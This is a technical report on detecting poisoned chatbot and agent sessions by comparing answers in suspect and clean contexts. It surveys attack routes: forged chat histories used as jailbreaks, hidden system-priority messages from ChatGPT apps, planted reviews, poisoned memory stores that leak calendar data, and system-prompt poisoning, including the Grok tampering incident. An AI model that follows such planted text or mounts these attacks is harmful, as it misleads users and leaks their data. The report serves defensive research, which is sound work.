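# Detecting Poisoned LLM Sessions by Comparing Behaviour Across Contexts

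## What a session contains and how it can be poisoned

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Chat assistants run on LLMs, as do software agents, which can also search the web, read email or place orders. The context is the text the model receives for one answer. The model has no other information to use except what training left in its weights. A session is a series of turns that share a growing context. It is poisoned if the context contains planted or corrupted text that can alter later answers. An answer may then go wrong long after that text entered the context, with nothing in the latest question to explain the error.

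One way to find poisoned sessions is to ask the model the same question twice, once in the suspect context and once in a context without the suspected text, and compare the answers. Most of the difficulty lies in building the second context and in the many reasons unrelated to poisoning why the answers may differ.

### The same text at every turn

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a study of forged chat histories, describes how the application joins the earlier messages and the new one into a single text at each turn, which the model then continues. The model starts afresh every time and does not remember the conversation. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, says that the interface is stateless and that the developer sends the whole history with each request. OpenAI's guide to conversation state also calls each request "independent and stateless".

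Both companies now offer to keep the history on their servers. The servers then do the resending, but little else changes. OpenAI still bills every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) in the chain as input. Govaerdhanan (2026), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum, says that Azure's version of the service rebuilds the full conversation on the server and puts all prior turns back into the model's input.

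A passage that enters the context in turn 2 is part of the input again in every later turn, unless the conversation outgrows the model's context limit. ChatGPT then drops part of the history and favours the newest and most relevant messages, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave. The user may not know which parts were dropped. Some applications replace old turns with a summary, which can presumably still contain a planted claim after the original is gone.

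### Who can write to the context

The operator, the company or developer that builds a product on the model, writes the system prompt, which gives standing instructions before the conversation starts. (OpenAI calls these instructions developer messages and uses "system" only for its own.) Other people and programs write most of the rest of the session.

| Part of the context | Who normally writes it | How an attacker's text can get in |
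|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Operator, sometimes the model's provider | Through a compromised configuration or an over-privileged app |
| User turns | User; sometimes the application, which adds data | In a document or message that the user pastes |
| Assistant turns | The model | As forged history |
| Retrieved documents | Third parties | On any page the attacker can publish or edit |
| Tool outputs | Programs, often passing on third-party text | In an email, a review, a bug report |
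| Tool descriptions and skills (installable instructions) | Their developers | In a tampered copy of a legitimate skill |
| Stored memory | The model, from earlier sessions | Through an instruction to save something |
| Messages from other agents | Other models | Through an agent with a poisoned context of its own |

*ARGUS* (2026), a proposal for defending agents, lists most of the lower rows as known entry points. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) traces such entry points through common application frameworks and reduces them to four cases: attacker text arrives in the user's content, in external data, in both, or with no other context.

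The labels on the parts of a session are less reliable than they look. Both OpenAI and Anthropic let developers send assistant turns that the model never produced. Several of Anthropic's recent models accept new system messages partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the opening one. OpenAI may also insert system messages without the developer's knowledge, so a defender with the application's complete logs may still lack the full context.

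Providers train their models to weigh the parts of a session differently. Under the Model Spec, tool outputs and quoted text carry no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. Under Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs count as information, not commands. These are trained tendencies, and a model can fail to follow them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's author as saying that for the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

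Wei and colleagues tested whether the missing boundary between the history and the new message lets an invented conversation pass as real history. They took a genuine conversation, embedded an invented one in the user's next message, and asked the model to repeat its own last reply. If it returned the invented reply, it had treated the forgery as history. Forged histories used to get around safety training raised the success rate for eliciting forbidden content to as much as 98% on GPT-3.5 and 86% on Llama-3. Newer models may well resist better, but they too receive the history and the new message in one sequence.

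*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which an outsider can write at the top of the hierarchy. The paper examines the third-party apps that run inside ChatGPT, of which there were 888 by May 2026. All apps in a chat share one context, which the paper describes as a flat store with no tags to show who wrote what. An app can add messages to this context through a function, and two undocumented parameters of that function give the message system priority and hide it from the user.

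### A shopping assistant

The rest of this report uses an invented example. In turn 1, a shopper tells an online store's assistant that she needs waterproof hiking boots for under $150. In turn 2, the assistant looks up customer reviews of two pairs, Alder and Birch. Only Alder is waterproof, but Birch's seller has planted a review. Turns 3 to 8 cover sizes, socks, delivery and returns. In turn 9, the shopper asks which boots to buy, and the assistant recommends Birch. A fresh session given her requirements and the honest reviews recommends Alder.

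Wang and colleagues produced a similar effect in a live product. One app planted a rule about which city to use for hotels, and when the user later used a different, harmless booking app, ChatGPT searched for rooms in Osaka instead of Tokyo. They validated the attack on six ChatGPT models, the newest being GPT-5.5 Thinking. Because the failure appeared in a different app from the one that planted the rule, an investigator who looks for the cause where the failure appeared can be misled.

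The planted review could contain an instruction telling the assistant to favour Birch, or a false claim, such as that Alder's seams leak after a month. Indirect injection (the usual name for injection through external content) can carry either, as SC Media notes in its coverage of a taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute. The false claim is harder to catch. A filter that looks for commands would miss it, and a model that treated every document strictly as information, as Anthropic asks, would still take in the claim that Alder leaks.

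The action does not look wrong either, because the shopper asked for a recommendation and got one. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompt injections along nine dimensions and calls this content-only manipulation, in which the agent takes the steps the user authorised and only the content changes. In one of the paper's examples, the agent summarises an invoice as asked but reports $50 instead of $500. Checking which tools an agent calls, and in what order, cannot show that the answer is right.

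Errors can also enter a context by accident. An honest reviewer may confuse the two boots, a product database may return last year's specification, or the assistant may misread a page in turn 3 and then build on the mistake. Comparison across contexts measures the effect of the text regardless of the writer's motive, so it can detect these cases too. Such an alarm is useful to a shopper, but it gives a security team looking for attackers one more case to rule out.

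### What the attacker can and cannot do

Jailbreaking is related to context injection, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and words his own turns so that the model breaks the provider's or the operator's rules, while in context injection the user is usually the victim. The terms are not used consistently. NIST's 2024 taxonomy filed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which the software developer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification, and slides that Vassilev presented for NIST in 2025 still put the two on one line. Willison's separation is more useful for building a detector, because the identity of the attacker determines which parts of the context are suspect. The forged histories of Wei and colleagues combine both attacks, since a user injects false context in order to jailbreak the model.

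Poisoning the training data, unlike poisoning a session, changes the model's weights. The attacker corrupts the text from which the model learns; SC Media cites research in which corrupting 0.1% of a dataset was enough for targeted manipulation. A fresh session runs on the same weights, so if the store's model had learned in training to prefer Birch, both sessions would recommend Birch. The comparison would show no difference unless the learned behaviour depended on a trigger that only one of the contexts contained.

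The attacker considered here can insert text into at least one part of the context but cannot change the weights. How much he knows varies. In *ContextLure* (2026), he can read but not alter the earlier, harmless turns, and can inject one item through a tool response, a web page or an email. This is a strong position because he can tailor the injected text to the conversation. For example, a seller who knew that the shopper wanted waterproof boots would write about leaking seams. *ARGUS* likewise assumes text written for the task at hand, and counts the attack as successful when the agent's next action is not equivalent, for the purposes of the task, to the one it would have taken in the clean context. This definition already compares two contexts, but the clean one is hypothetical, and a detector has to actually run the agent in it.

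Conditional plants make that comparison harder because they alter answers only on chosen questions. If the review takes effect only when the shopper asks what to buy, a test question about delivery times gets the same reply in both sessions. Chang and colleagues warn that defences which test an agent with a substitute task miss such a plant whenever the task doesn't meet the plant's condition.

Other attacks persist after the session ends. In a documented case against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein made the assistant write the requested summary and then ask whether it had helped. Either answer triggered Copilot to store a malicious instruction in its memory, which persisted across conversations. A new chat that loads the same memory therefore can't be used as a clean reference.

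An attacker can also split the planted instructions across several inputs. In an attack on the coding agent Devin, two web pages each held part of them. A filter that inspects inputs one at a time may pass both pages. Comparing behaviour across contexts has a better chance of detecting the attack, because it tests the pages' combined effect. Chang and colleagues also looked at nine benchmarks and found that most concentrated on attacks that are visible, unconditional, contained in a single passage, and don't change the agent's stored state. A good detection rate on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method would detect the attack in the Copilot case.

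### What the defender can compare

Suppose the store suspects that the boot-shopping session is poisoned. It can keep the shopper's requirements, leave out the doubtful review, and ask the model again which boots to buy. If the recommendation changes from Birch to Alder, the review is a plausible cause. Anyone with developer access can build such a reference context, because the interface that accepts an attacker's invented assistant turns also accepts an edited history. A user at a chat window can do little more than open a new chat and retype the question.

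Access also determines what the defender can measure. A defender with text access sees only the model's answers, and may not see all the text it generates. OpenAI, for example, hides its models' raw reasoning and returns it to developers in encrypted form. Since models usually pick their words partly at random, two answers may differ by chance, so the defender has to ask several times. Token probabilities, which the model assigns to each possible next token, are a more sensitive measure. The probability of "Alder" might fall from 0.95 to 0.60 while the assistant still recommends Alder, and only someone who sees the probabilities would notice. Internal activations are the values that the network computes on the way to those probabilities. Reading them generally requires control of the machine that runs the model, which the provider has, as does anyone who hosts an open-weight model.

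### Hits and false alarms

The defender usually turns whatever they measure into a score for each session and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The table gives invented scores for ten of the store's sessions, five with the planted review and five without.

| Session | Planted review | Recommended in the session | Recommended in the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | yes | Birch | Alder | 0.90 |
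| P2 | yes | Birch | Alder | 0.75 |
| P3 | yes | Birch | Alder | 0.60 |
| P4 | yes | Birch | Alder | 0.30 |
| P5 | yes | Alder | Alder | 0.18 |
| C1 | no | Alder | Alder | 0.05 |
| C2 | no | Alder | Alder | 0.08 |
| C3 | no | Alder | Alder | 0.15 |
| C4 | no | Alder | Alder | 0.20 |
| C5 | no | Cedar | Alder | 0.65 |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, here four out of five, or 80%. It describes the attack and the model, not a detector.

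With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags P1, P2 and P3, so its true-positive rate, the share of poisoned sessions it flags, is 60%. It also flags C5, a clean session, so its false-positive rate, the share of clean sessions it flags, is 20%. In turn 5 of C5, the shopper mentioned that she has wide feet, and the assistant sensibly switched to a third boot. The detector flagged the session because the reference context lacked that remark.

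Lowering the threshold can catch more poisoned sessions, but it can also raise the false-positive rate. At 0.25, the detector also catches P4, with no additional false positives. Catching P5 would require a threshold of about 0.17, which would also flag C4 and double the false-positive rate to 40%.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random poisoned session scores higher than a random clean one. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, so AUROC doesn't depend on choosing one. Five poisoned and five clean sessions make 25 pairs. Poisoned sessions P1 and P2 outscore all five clean sessions, P3 and P4 outscore four each, and P5 outscores three. The poisoned session therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. A detector that guessed at random would get 0.5.

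Session P5 is hard to detect with any method that compares behaviour. It counts as poisoned because the planted review is in its context and could still do harm in turn 10. But in turn 9 the assistant recommended the right boots, and there was hardly any difference to detect. If an evaluator counts only the attacks that worked, the detector's true-positive rate at the same threshold of 0.5 is 75% instead of 60%.

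## How planted content changes later answers

Planted text can stay in a session for many turns without visible effect, as it did in session P5, and it can reach a later answer by several routes. The application resends it to the model at every turn. The assistant may repeat it in a reply, which then becomes part of the context. Someone may have forged it as one of the assistant's earlier turns. A memory store can also carry it into new sessions, long after the page or email it came from is gone. The route determines where and when a detector has to look.

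### Text that waits in the context

Wang and colleagues' attack on hotel searches in ChatGPT relies only on the model rereading the conversation. The planted rule has no effect until the user asks for hotels. The message containing the rule also includes an instruction to print only a short pleasantry, so the only sign of the injection the user can see is a line wishing her a good trip.

The two hidden parameters make the attack stronger, but the documented function is enough without them. Of the 888 apps, 75 use that function for ordinary purposes such as asking the model to summarise results. The researchers scanned the apps' code and found none that used the hidden parameters. GPT-5.2 Thinking treated messages from apps as if the user had written them, so for that model the researchers worded the planted text as a user correcting herself. Their results table has only a tick for each model,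 so it doesn't show how often the attack works.

In another version, the planted message instructs the model to call the hotel app immediately. This can do more damage, for instance by confirming a booking, but an attentive user is more likely to notice it. The waiting version is harder for a detector to catch because it is a conditional plant, which affects only questions about hotels.

### How long the effect lasts

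*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) measured whether planted content loses its effect as a conversation continues. The experiment used four kinds of content: a false fact, a preference (such as always recommending one programming language), a persona (such as talking like a pirate) and an instruction (such as sharing user information freely). The experimenter planted the content at turn 0, followed it with unrelated turns, and at intervals up to turn 20 asked a new question designed to bring out the planted behaviour. A separate model judged whether the answer showed that behaviour.

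Wang ran this on three models, with five seeds for each combination of model and content. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, so the seeds changed the wording of the questions and the filler instead. The table shows how many of the five runs had the model adopting the planted content at turn 0 and at turn 20.

| Planted content | Qwen2.5-coder-3B | Qwen2.5-coder-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
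|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 0 → 5 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 |
| Preference | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |
| Persona | 5 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 3 → 5 |
| Instruction | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 5 |

Only the preference behaved the same way everywhere. The persona faded on both Qwen models and grew on GPT-4o-mini. In three of the twelve cells, the effect was absent at turn 0 and present in all five runs at turn 20. (The paper's text counts four such cells, but in its own table the fourth, GPT-4o-mini with the persona, starts at three out of five.)

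A shorter run on Llama-3.1-8B, with ten seeds and ten turns, gave another pattern. The preference and the instruction held in all ten runs, the number of runs showing the persona fell from nine to one, and the model corrected the false fact every time. These results are too weak to support a general law of decay, because the models are small and were old by 2026, and five unanimous runs are still compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. Wang also has no tested explanation for the late onset.

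The results bear on when to test. In nine of the twelve cells, the planted content shows up at turn 0, at turn 20 or at both. A perfect detector that ran once at turn 0 would find six of the nine, and one that ran once at turn 20 would find seven. Finding all nine requires testing at both turns. A store that checks a session only when a new document arrives is following the turn 0 schedule. It would do better to check again just before the assistant gives advice or takes an action that matters, which in the boot session means turn 9.

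The scoring also needs care. Wang compared the judging model with a simple keyword search, and on false facts the search wrongly flagged 83% of the cases that the judging model classified as clean. For example, a search for "Lyon" would flag the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris, not Lyon."

### The assistant's own replies

Wang suggests that the effect of planted content can persist, or even grow, because chat models learn in training to stay consistent with their own context, so a model that has accepted something tends to reinforce it. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the planted text stayed in the context along with the replies it had influenced. Testing it would require deleting the planted text partway through, keeping the replies, and checking whether the effect persisted.

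Another of Wang's experiments gives the idea some indirect support. Wang asked models to check their own answers for planted preferences or instructions within the contaminated context. GPT-4o-mini adopted the planted content in 75% of answers both with and without the check. The rate fell from 100% to 55% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 100% to 80% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. On Claude Sonnet 4 it rose from 70% to 80%, though with 20 runs in each condition that is a difference of two runs. When a separate call without the shared context did the checking, the rate fell on all eight models in another panel, by between 20% and 79%. Because the panels differ, the two sets of figures don't measure the benefit of isolation exactly. Still, a defender has little reason to rely on a poisoned session to check its own answers.

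Planted content can also spread from one agent to another. Wang chained four agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, and planted content only in the first. The content appeared in the first agent's output in 40 of 100 runs, and in the output of the fourth agent, whose job was to validate the work, in 75. The later agents received the content only through messages, tool results or a shared tool registry, all from inside the system, so a filter on incoming web pages and emails would have had nothing to inspect at that point.

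The same thing can happen within one session. Suppose that in turn 3 the shopper asks about sizes, and the assistant adds that some buyers have complained about leaks in the Alder boots. The store later removes the planted review and asks the model again. The assistant's remark about leaks is still in the context, so the model may recommend Birch again, and the comparison would then show no difference. A reference context therefore has to leave out both the planted text and any replies it may have influenced.

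### Forged turns

Anyone who can edit the history that the application sends can insert statements the assistant never made. Wei and colleagues did this by forging histories inside an ordinary user message, but many websites allow an easier way.

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied 17 plugins that add chatbots running on commercial models to websites. They found the plugins' code on 10,417 sites in a large public archive of web pages from August 2024. Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 sites, send the conversation history from the visitor's browser with each request and don't check whether it has been altered. A visitor can therefore change the record of what the assistant said, or insert a system message that the site's owner didn't write. In the researchers' experiments, forging the history made it three to eight times as easy to get unintended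 behaviour, such as making a customer-service bot write code.

Only some of the 8,000 sites are working targets. The researchers counted sites by markers in the page code, and when they visited 200 at random, 125 had a chatbot that answered. The makers of the most widely used plugin also fixed the critical problems after the researchers reported them, but many of the other plugins remained vulnerable.

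In these cases the visitor attacks the site's owner, the reverse of the boot example, but the consequences for a detector are similar. If the store builds its reference context from the history in the browser's request, any forged turns will be in both contexts and their effect will cancel out. The store can easily detect forged turns by keeping a copy of every reply on the server and comparing it with the submitted history, without running the model.

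Kaya and colleagues also found the weakness that Birch's seller exploits. Fifteen of the 17 plugins can collect text from the website for the chatbot to use in its answers, and they don't separate the owner's product descriptions from customers' reviews. In a manual audit of randomly chosen e-commerce sites, about 13% had already exposed their chatbots to third-party text. Most plugins also put such text into the context without the low-priority label that providers offer for outside data. When plugins blurred the boundaries between roles in this way, injected prompts got the chatbot to do unauthorised tasks in 25% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 25% when the boundaries were kept. A stricter system prompt could block many of these attacks, but it gave little protection against attempts to make the chatbot call one of its own tools with false inputs.

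### Poisoned memory

Planted text can also affect later sessions through a memory store, a set of notes about the user that many assistants keep and the application adds to later sessions. In some products, the model selects what to save and saves it with a tool call. In others, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and writes the notes. Either way, a document that the user opened once can leave behind a note that looks like something the user said.

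*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) divides such an attack into three steps, all of which must succeed. The assistant must save the false memory, the system must retrieve it in a later session, and the model must act on it. The attacker controls only a document and sees neither the memory store nor the later conversation. For the first step, the researchers used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. Of these, 500 concerned what the assistant says, such as a preference for a brand, and 200 concerned what it does with its tools, such as where it uploads files. The researchers reused one template for all the documents, developed by trial and error against other models' responses.

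The later steps used 400 of the memories in new sessions without the document. Half the tasks in these sessions were related to the false memory. The table shows how often models with their own memory tool saved the false memory, and how often they acted on it in a related task once it was in the context.

| Model | Saved: conversation | Saved: tool use | Acted on: conversation | Acted on: tool use |
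|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the least likely to save planted memories, especially those about tool use. Once such a memory was in place, the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks. Saving rates also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything when the researchers arranged documents and memory as OpenAI's products do, and less when they arranged them as Claude or Gemini does.

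When a separate program chose which memories to retrieve, it retrieved the false ones in at least 90% of related tasks. It also retrieved them in 3% to 8% of unrelated conversations and 13% to 18% of unrelated tool-use tasks. Across all three steps, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related tool-use tasks, depending on the model. It succeeded in at most 1% of unrelated conversations and 5% of unrelated tool-use tasks.

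The researchers then tried some of the attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 out of 25 planted the memory on each. They had picked attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the result shows that these attacks carry over to real products but gives little indication of how often a new attack would work.

These figures matter when choosing a test question. If a seller has planted a memory that the user prefers Birch, asking the assistant to summarise a contract will almost never reveal it, because the system won't retrieve the memory and the model wouldn't use it if it did. The question has to be about boots, or at least about shopping. A defender who doesn't know what the false memory might be about could start by reading the store. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried to detect poisoned documents before they did any harm. One of their methods, probing the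 models' internal activations, separated poisoned from clean documents well.

### Whether stored poison fades

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tested whether a stored memory affects an agent less as the user goes on to other things. They used OpenClaw and Claude Code, two agents that work with files and tools on the user's machine. The researchers hid a rule for a common office task in a question-and-answer text, which they gave to the agent as plain text, an image or a PDF. One rule told the agent to invite an outside account whenever it created a calendar event, which would leak the details of every meeting.

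Averaged over three underlying models, OpenClaw wrote the rule into memory in 73.7% of trials and Claude Code in 66.9%. In new sessions, the rule caused a leak in 55.5% of OpenClaw trials and 81.7% of Claude Code trials. Claude Code's leak rate is higher than its write rate, so the new-session trials evidently began with the rule already in memory, and their leak rates apply only after a successful injection.

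The rule sometimes caused few leaks in the session in which it arrived. With Qwen3-Max as its model, Claude Code leaked data in 6.4% of those sessions and in 70% of later ones. For OpenClaw with the same model, the rate fell from 43.3% to 30.8%. A security team that watches only the session in which an agent reads a suspicious file could therefore miss most of the harm in one product and see much of it in another.

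To test whether the effect fades, Huang and colleagues gave the agents up to five harmless question-answering tasks between the injection and the trigger, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. They reported no general, steady decline, and the rates did move up and down along the way. But after five tasks, all eight combinations of agent and office task were below their starting rates, by about 14 percentage points on average.

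| Office task | Claude Code, after 0 and 5 harmless tasks | OpenClaw, after 0 and 5 harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 96.7% → 93.3% | 90.0% → 86.7% |
| Email | 93.3% → 86.7% | 36.7% → 10.0% |
| Shared documents | 83.3% → 76.7% | 73.3% → 63.3% |
| Form | 86.7% → 50.0% | 83.3% → 66.7% |

The percentages move in steps of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 trials in each cell, so a drop of 3.3 points is a single trial. The larger drops are harder to attribute to chance. On this evidence, harmless use weakens some stored rules but barely affects others, so poison can't be relied on to wear off. Five tasks is also a short period compared with how long a memory store stays in use.

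The researchers also tested a warning, placed before and after the user's request, that told the agent not to save rules from outside sources and to ask before acting on stored rules that might disclose information. In the calendar task, the warning cut the share of PDFs that poisoned Claude Code's memory from 83.3% to 6.7%, but for plain text the share fell only from 96.7% to 84.4%. Once the rule was in memory, the leak rate was 96.7% with or without the warning.

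### Copies in the memory store

A memory system rarely stores text unchanged. It may extract facts, merge notes or link entries, so a planted instruction can end up reworded or split up. The agent may also act on the instruction in a later session and then save an account of what it did, which adds a second copy to the store.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for following this process through five memory systems. Its 155 task sequences cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The attacker's text enters once, at the end of a tool result. Each later task starts with a fresh context plus whatever the system retrieves from memory, so the text can affect those tasks only through memory.

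The benchmark distinguishes persistence, in which the system retrieves an entry written when the poison first arrived, from propagation, in which it retrieves one that a later session created or rewrote. The difference matters for cleanup because deleting the original entry leaves the copies in place. Searching for the attacker's exact words is also unreliable, since a later session may have reworded them. Yang and colleagues had a model judge whether each entry kept the planted text in full, paraphrased it, or kept only a fragment.

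Two measures describe how far the poison spreads. The first is the share of task sequences in which the attacker succeeds at least once after the injection. The second is the share of all later tasks in which the attacker succeeds. If ten tasks follow the injection and the attacker succeeds in one, the sequence counts in full towards the first measure but scores 10% on the second. A detector that tests one later task at random is much more likely to catch an attack that scores high on the second measure.

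Thirty-one of the sequences mix tasks from all four areas in a single memory, to test whether something the agent read during a banking task affects its travel bookings. Another 31 add about 500 harmless old messages before a mixed sequence, to test whether a fuller memory weakens the attack. None of the five systems was immune, though their vulnerability varied widely, and adapting the planted text to each memory system raised the attack's success by roughly 2% to 31%. A result for one memory system is therefore a poor guide to another, even when both run the same model.

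### False statements without instructions

Most of the attacks described so far contain a command to save something, invite someone or search in another city, but a planted falsehood doesn't need one. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested plain false statements on a memory system from his own company, using LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about a user's past conversations.

In one of the benchmark's cases, the user has 20 Spotify playlists. The planted memory is a short exchange in which the user asks how many there are and the assistant answers 15. It has the same form and kind of timestamp as a genuine memory. Karunanidhi wrote three such exchanges for each of 120 questions, in a single pass and without tuning them to the system. Together they made up 1.2% of the stored text. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. Only part of the drop came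 from the model repeating the false answer, because planted entries can also push the true ones out of the search results.

The system screened everything before storing it. Its filter caught 83.2% of ordinary indirect injections and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words, but it stopped none of the 360 planted memories. A better filter of the same kind would probably miss them too. The sentence about 15 playlists differs from the true one only in the number, so a filter would need the right number to detect the error. It could compare new memories with old ones and flag the conflict between 15 and 20, but people delete playlists, and the newer figure is often right.

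If a filter can't judge the statement, the system can still consider where it came from. Karunanidhi's system ranks memories by a score that adds two parts, one for similarity to the question and one for trust in the channel through which the memory arrived. Write the weights of the two parts as *w*<sub>s</sub> and *w*<sub>t</sub>. An untrusted memory then outranks a trusted one whenever

*w*<sub>s</sub> × (its lead in similarity) > *w*<sub>t</sub> × (its deficit in trust).

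With the weights that the company shipped, a lead of 0.175 in similarity was enough to offset an untrusted memory's lower trust score. The planted memories gained 0.32 because their wording resembled the question, so the trust score had no measurable effect. Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust until an untrusted memory lost 0.245 points. Because similarity can contribute at most 0.45 points, an untrusted memory then needed a similarity lead of about 0.54 out of a possible 1, which few memories will have.

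The heavier weight raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most of the untrusted memories were harmless and none was needed for the answers. But when the true answers had also come through untrusted channels, accuracy fell to 4%, because the system no longer retrieved them. The boot store would have the same problem, because its honest reviews come through the same channel as the planted one. Blocking that channel would leave the assistant with no reviews.

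The playlists also help explain why models differ over false facts. Llama-3.1-8B could reject the claim that Lyon is the capital of France because it had learned otherwise in training, which is also Wang's explanation. This can't fully explain the difference, since both Qwen models ended up accepting their false facts. No model has learned how many playlists a particular user has or whether a particular pair of boots leaks, so it can rely only on the context to answer such questions.

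A defender who compares answers across contexts doesn't need to recognise a false sentence. If the model outputs 15 with the doubtful memories and 20 without them, those memories have changed the answer, however innocent they look. But the defender can't just empty the memory and ask again, because the model would then have no source for the number and its answer would change even in a healthy session. The second context has to keep the genuine entries and leave out the planted ones, and the defender has to choose them before knowing for certain which are which.

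## Attacks through the system prompt

A defender who distrusts a review or a stored memory can ask the assistant again without it. The system prompt is harder to leave out, because the boot store's assistant needs it to know what the store sells, how returns work and what tone to take. Most comparisons will therefore keep the system prompt in both contexts, which makes an attacker's changes to it harder to detect.

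Attackers have other reasons to target the system prompt. Providers train models to give it more weight than anything the user writes. The application sends it in every session, so one edit reaches every customer, whereas Birch's seller has to wait for a shopper whose assistant looks up his review. Users can rarely read the system prompt. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded no disclosure for the hosted services of DeepSeek and Meta or for the frontier systems of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

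*System Prompt Poisoning* (Li, Guo and Cai, 2025) lists several ways an attacker can poison a system prompt. The attacker can exploit a flaw in the application, compromise a library it depends on, or intercept the traffic between the developer and the model. They can also publish an app or library with a poisoned prompt already in it and wait for people to install it. In the paper's threat model, the attacker can rewrite the system prompt but can't control the users' questions or alter the model.

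### One input or a whole set

Write *f*(*s*, *x*) for the model's output given system prompt *s* and user input *x*. In a prompt injection, as Li and colleagues define it, the attacker finds an altered input *x*\* such that

*f*(*s*, *x*\*) ≠ *f*(*s*, *x*).

In system prompt poisoning, he finds an altered system prompt *s*\* such that

*f*(*s*\*, *x*) ≠ *f*(*s*, *x*) for every *x* in a set *X*.

The users' inputs don't change. *X* only has to contain one input, so the definition also covers an attack on a single topic. It doesn't require harm, so it also covers an operator changing "be brief" to "be thorough", which alters nearly every output. A detector built on this definition would find changes, but someone would still have to decide which are attacks.

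Li and colleagues tried three strategies. Brute-force poisoning adds a plain instruction that contradicts the task, such as telling a model that rates the mood of sentences to lower every score. Adaptive in-context poisoning adds worked examples with wrong answers, which the model then imitates. Adaptive chain-of-thought poisoning adds examples with faulty step-by-step reasoning, which teach the model a bad method as well as bad answers. A helper model wrote the poisoned prompts, taking about two seconds on average for brute force and around five minutes for the others.

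The researchers ran each strategy on 500 maths problems and on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. They varied whether the system prompt was marked as one, and whether the questions came as separate requests or as turns in one conversation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for separate requests with a marked system prompt, with maths first and programming second.

| Model | Not poisoned | Brute force | In-context | Chain-of-thought |
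|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2 / 95.7 | 0.8 / 8.5 | 2.4 / 15.2 | 1.8 / 17.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 89.6 / 89.0 | 25.2 / 18.9 | 39.4 / 23.8 | 41.0 / 25.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.4 / 97.0 | 3.0 / 3.7 | 2.2 / 5.5 | 3.2 / 10.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.4 / 90.2 | 37.4 / 16.5 | 40.6 / 25.0 | 39.2 / 23.2 |

All three strategies worked on every model. The models that reason before answering lost almost all their performance in maths. The reasoning itself seems to be part of the cause, since the two Gemini rows differ only in that setting. Li and colleagues conclude that maths suffers more than programming, but this holds only for the reasoning models. They also say the example-based strategies were slightly more effective in programming, but in their results brute force did the most damage there in all sixteen combinations of model and setting.

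The effect was weakest in conversations with an unmarked system prompt, where GPT-4o mini still got 48% to 62% of the maths problems right. The effect hardly wore off over time, and the accuracy of the two reasoning models stayed mostly below 15% in conversations of 500 turns. Repeating the original instructions in every user message didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash either, as one would expect if models give the system prompt priority over the user.

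An assistant that gets only 1% of its maths right won't stay in service for long, though. These experiments measure how far models obey a corrupted system prompt, but they give little idea of how long the corruption would go unnoticed.

### Grok in May 2025

A crude change can be very conspicuous. In one public case, on 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions on the social network X. A user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary got a reply about violence against white farmers, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

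xAI's statement, which 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes, blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies to users on X. Someone had made the change at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time. It "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and xAI said that it violated the company's policies. The company admitted that whoever did this had circumvented its code review for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten the reviews and set up a monitoring team that works around the clock.

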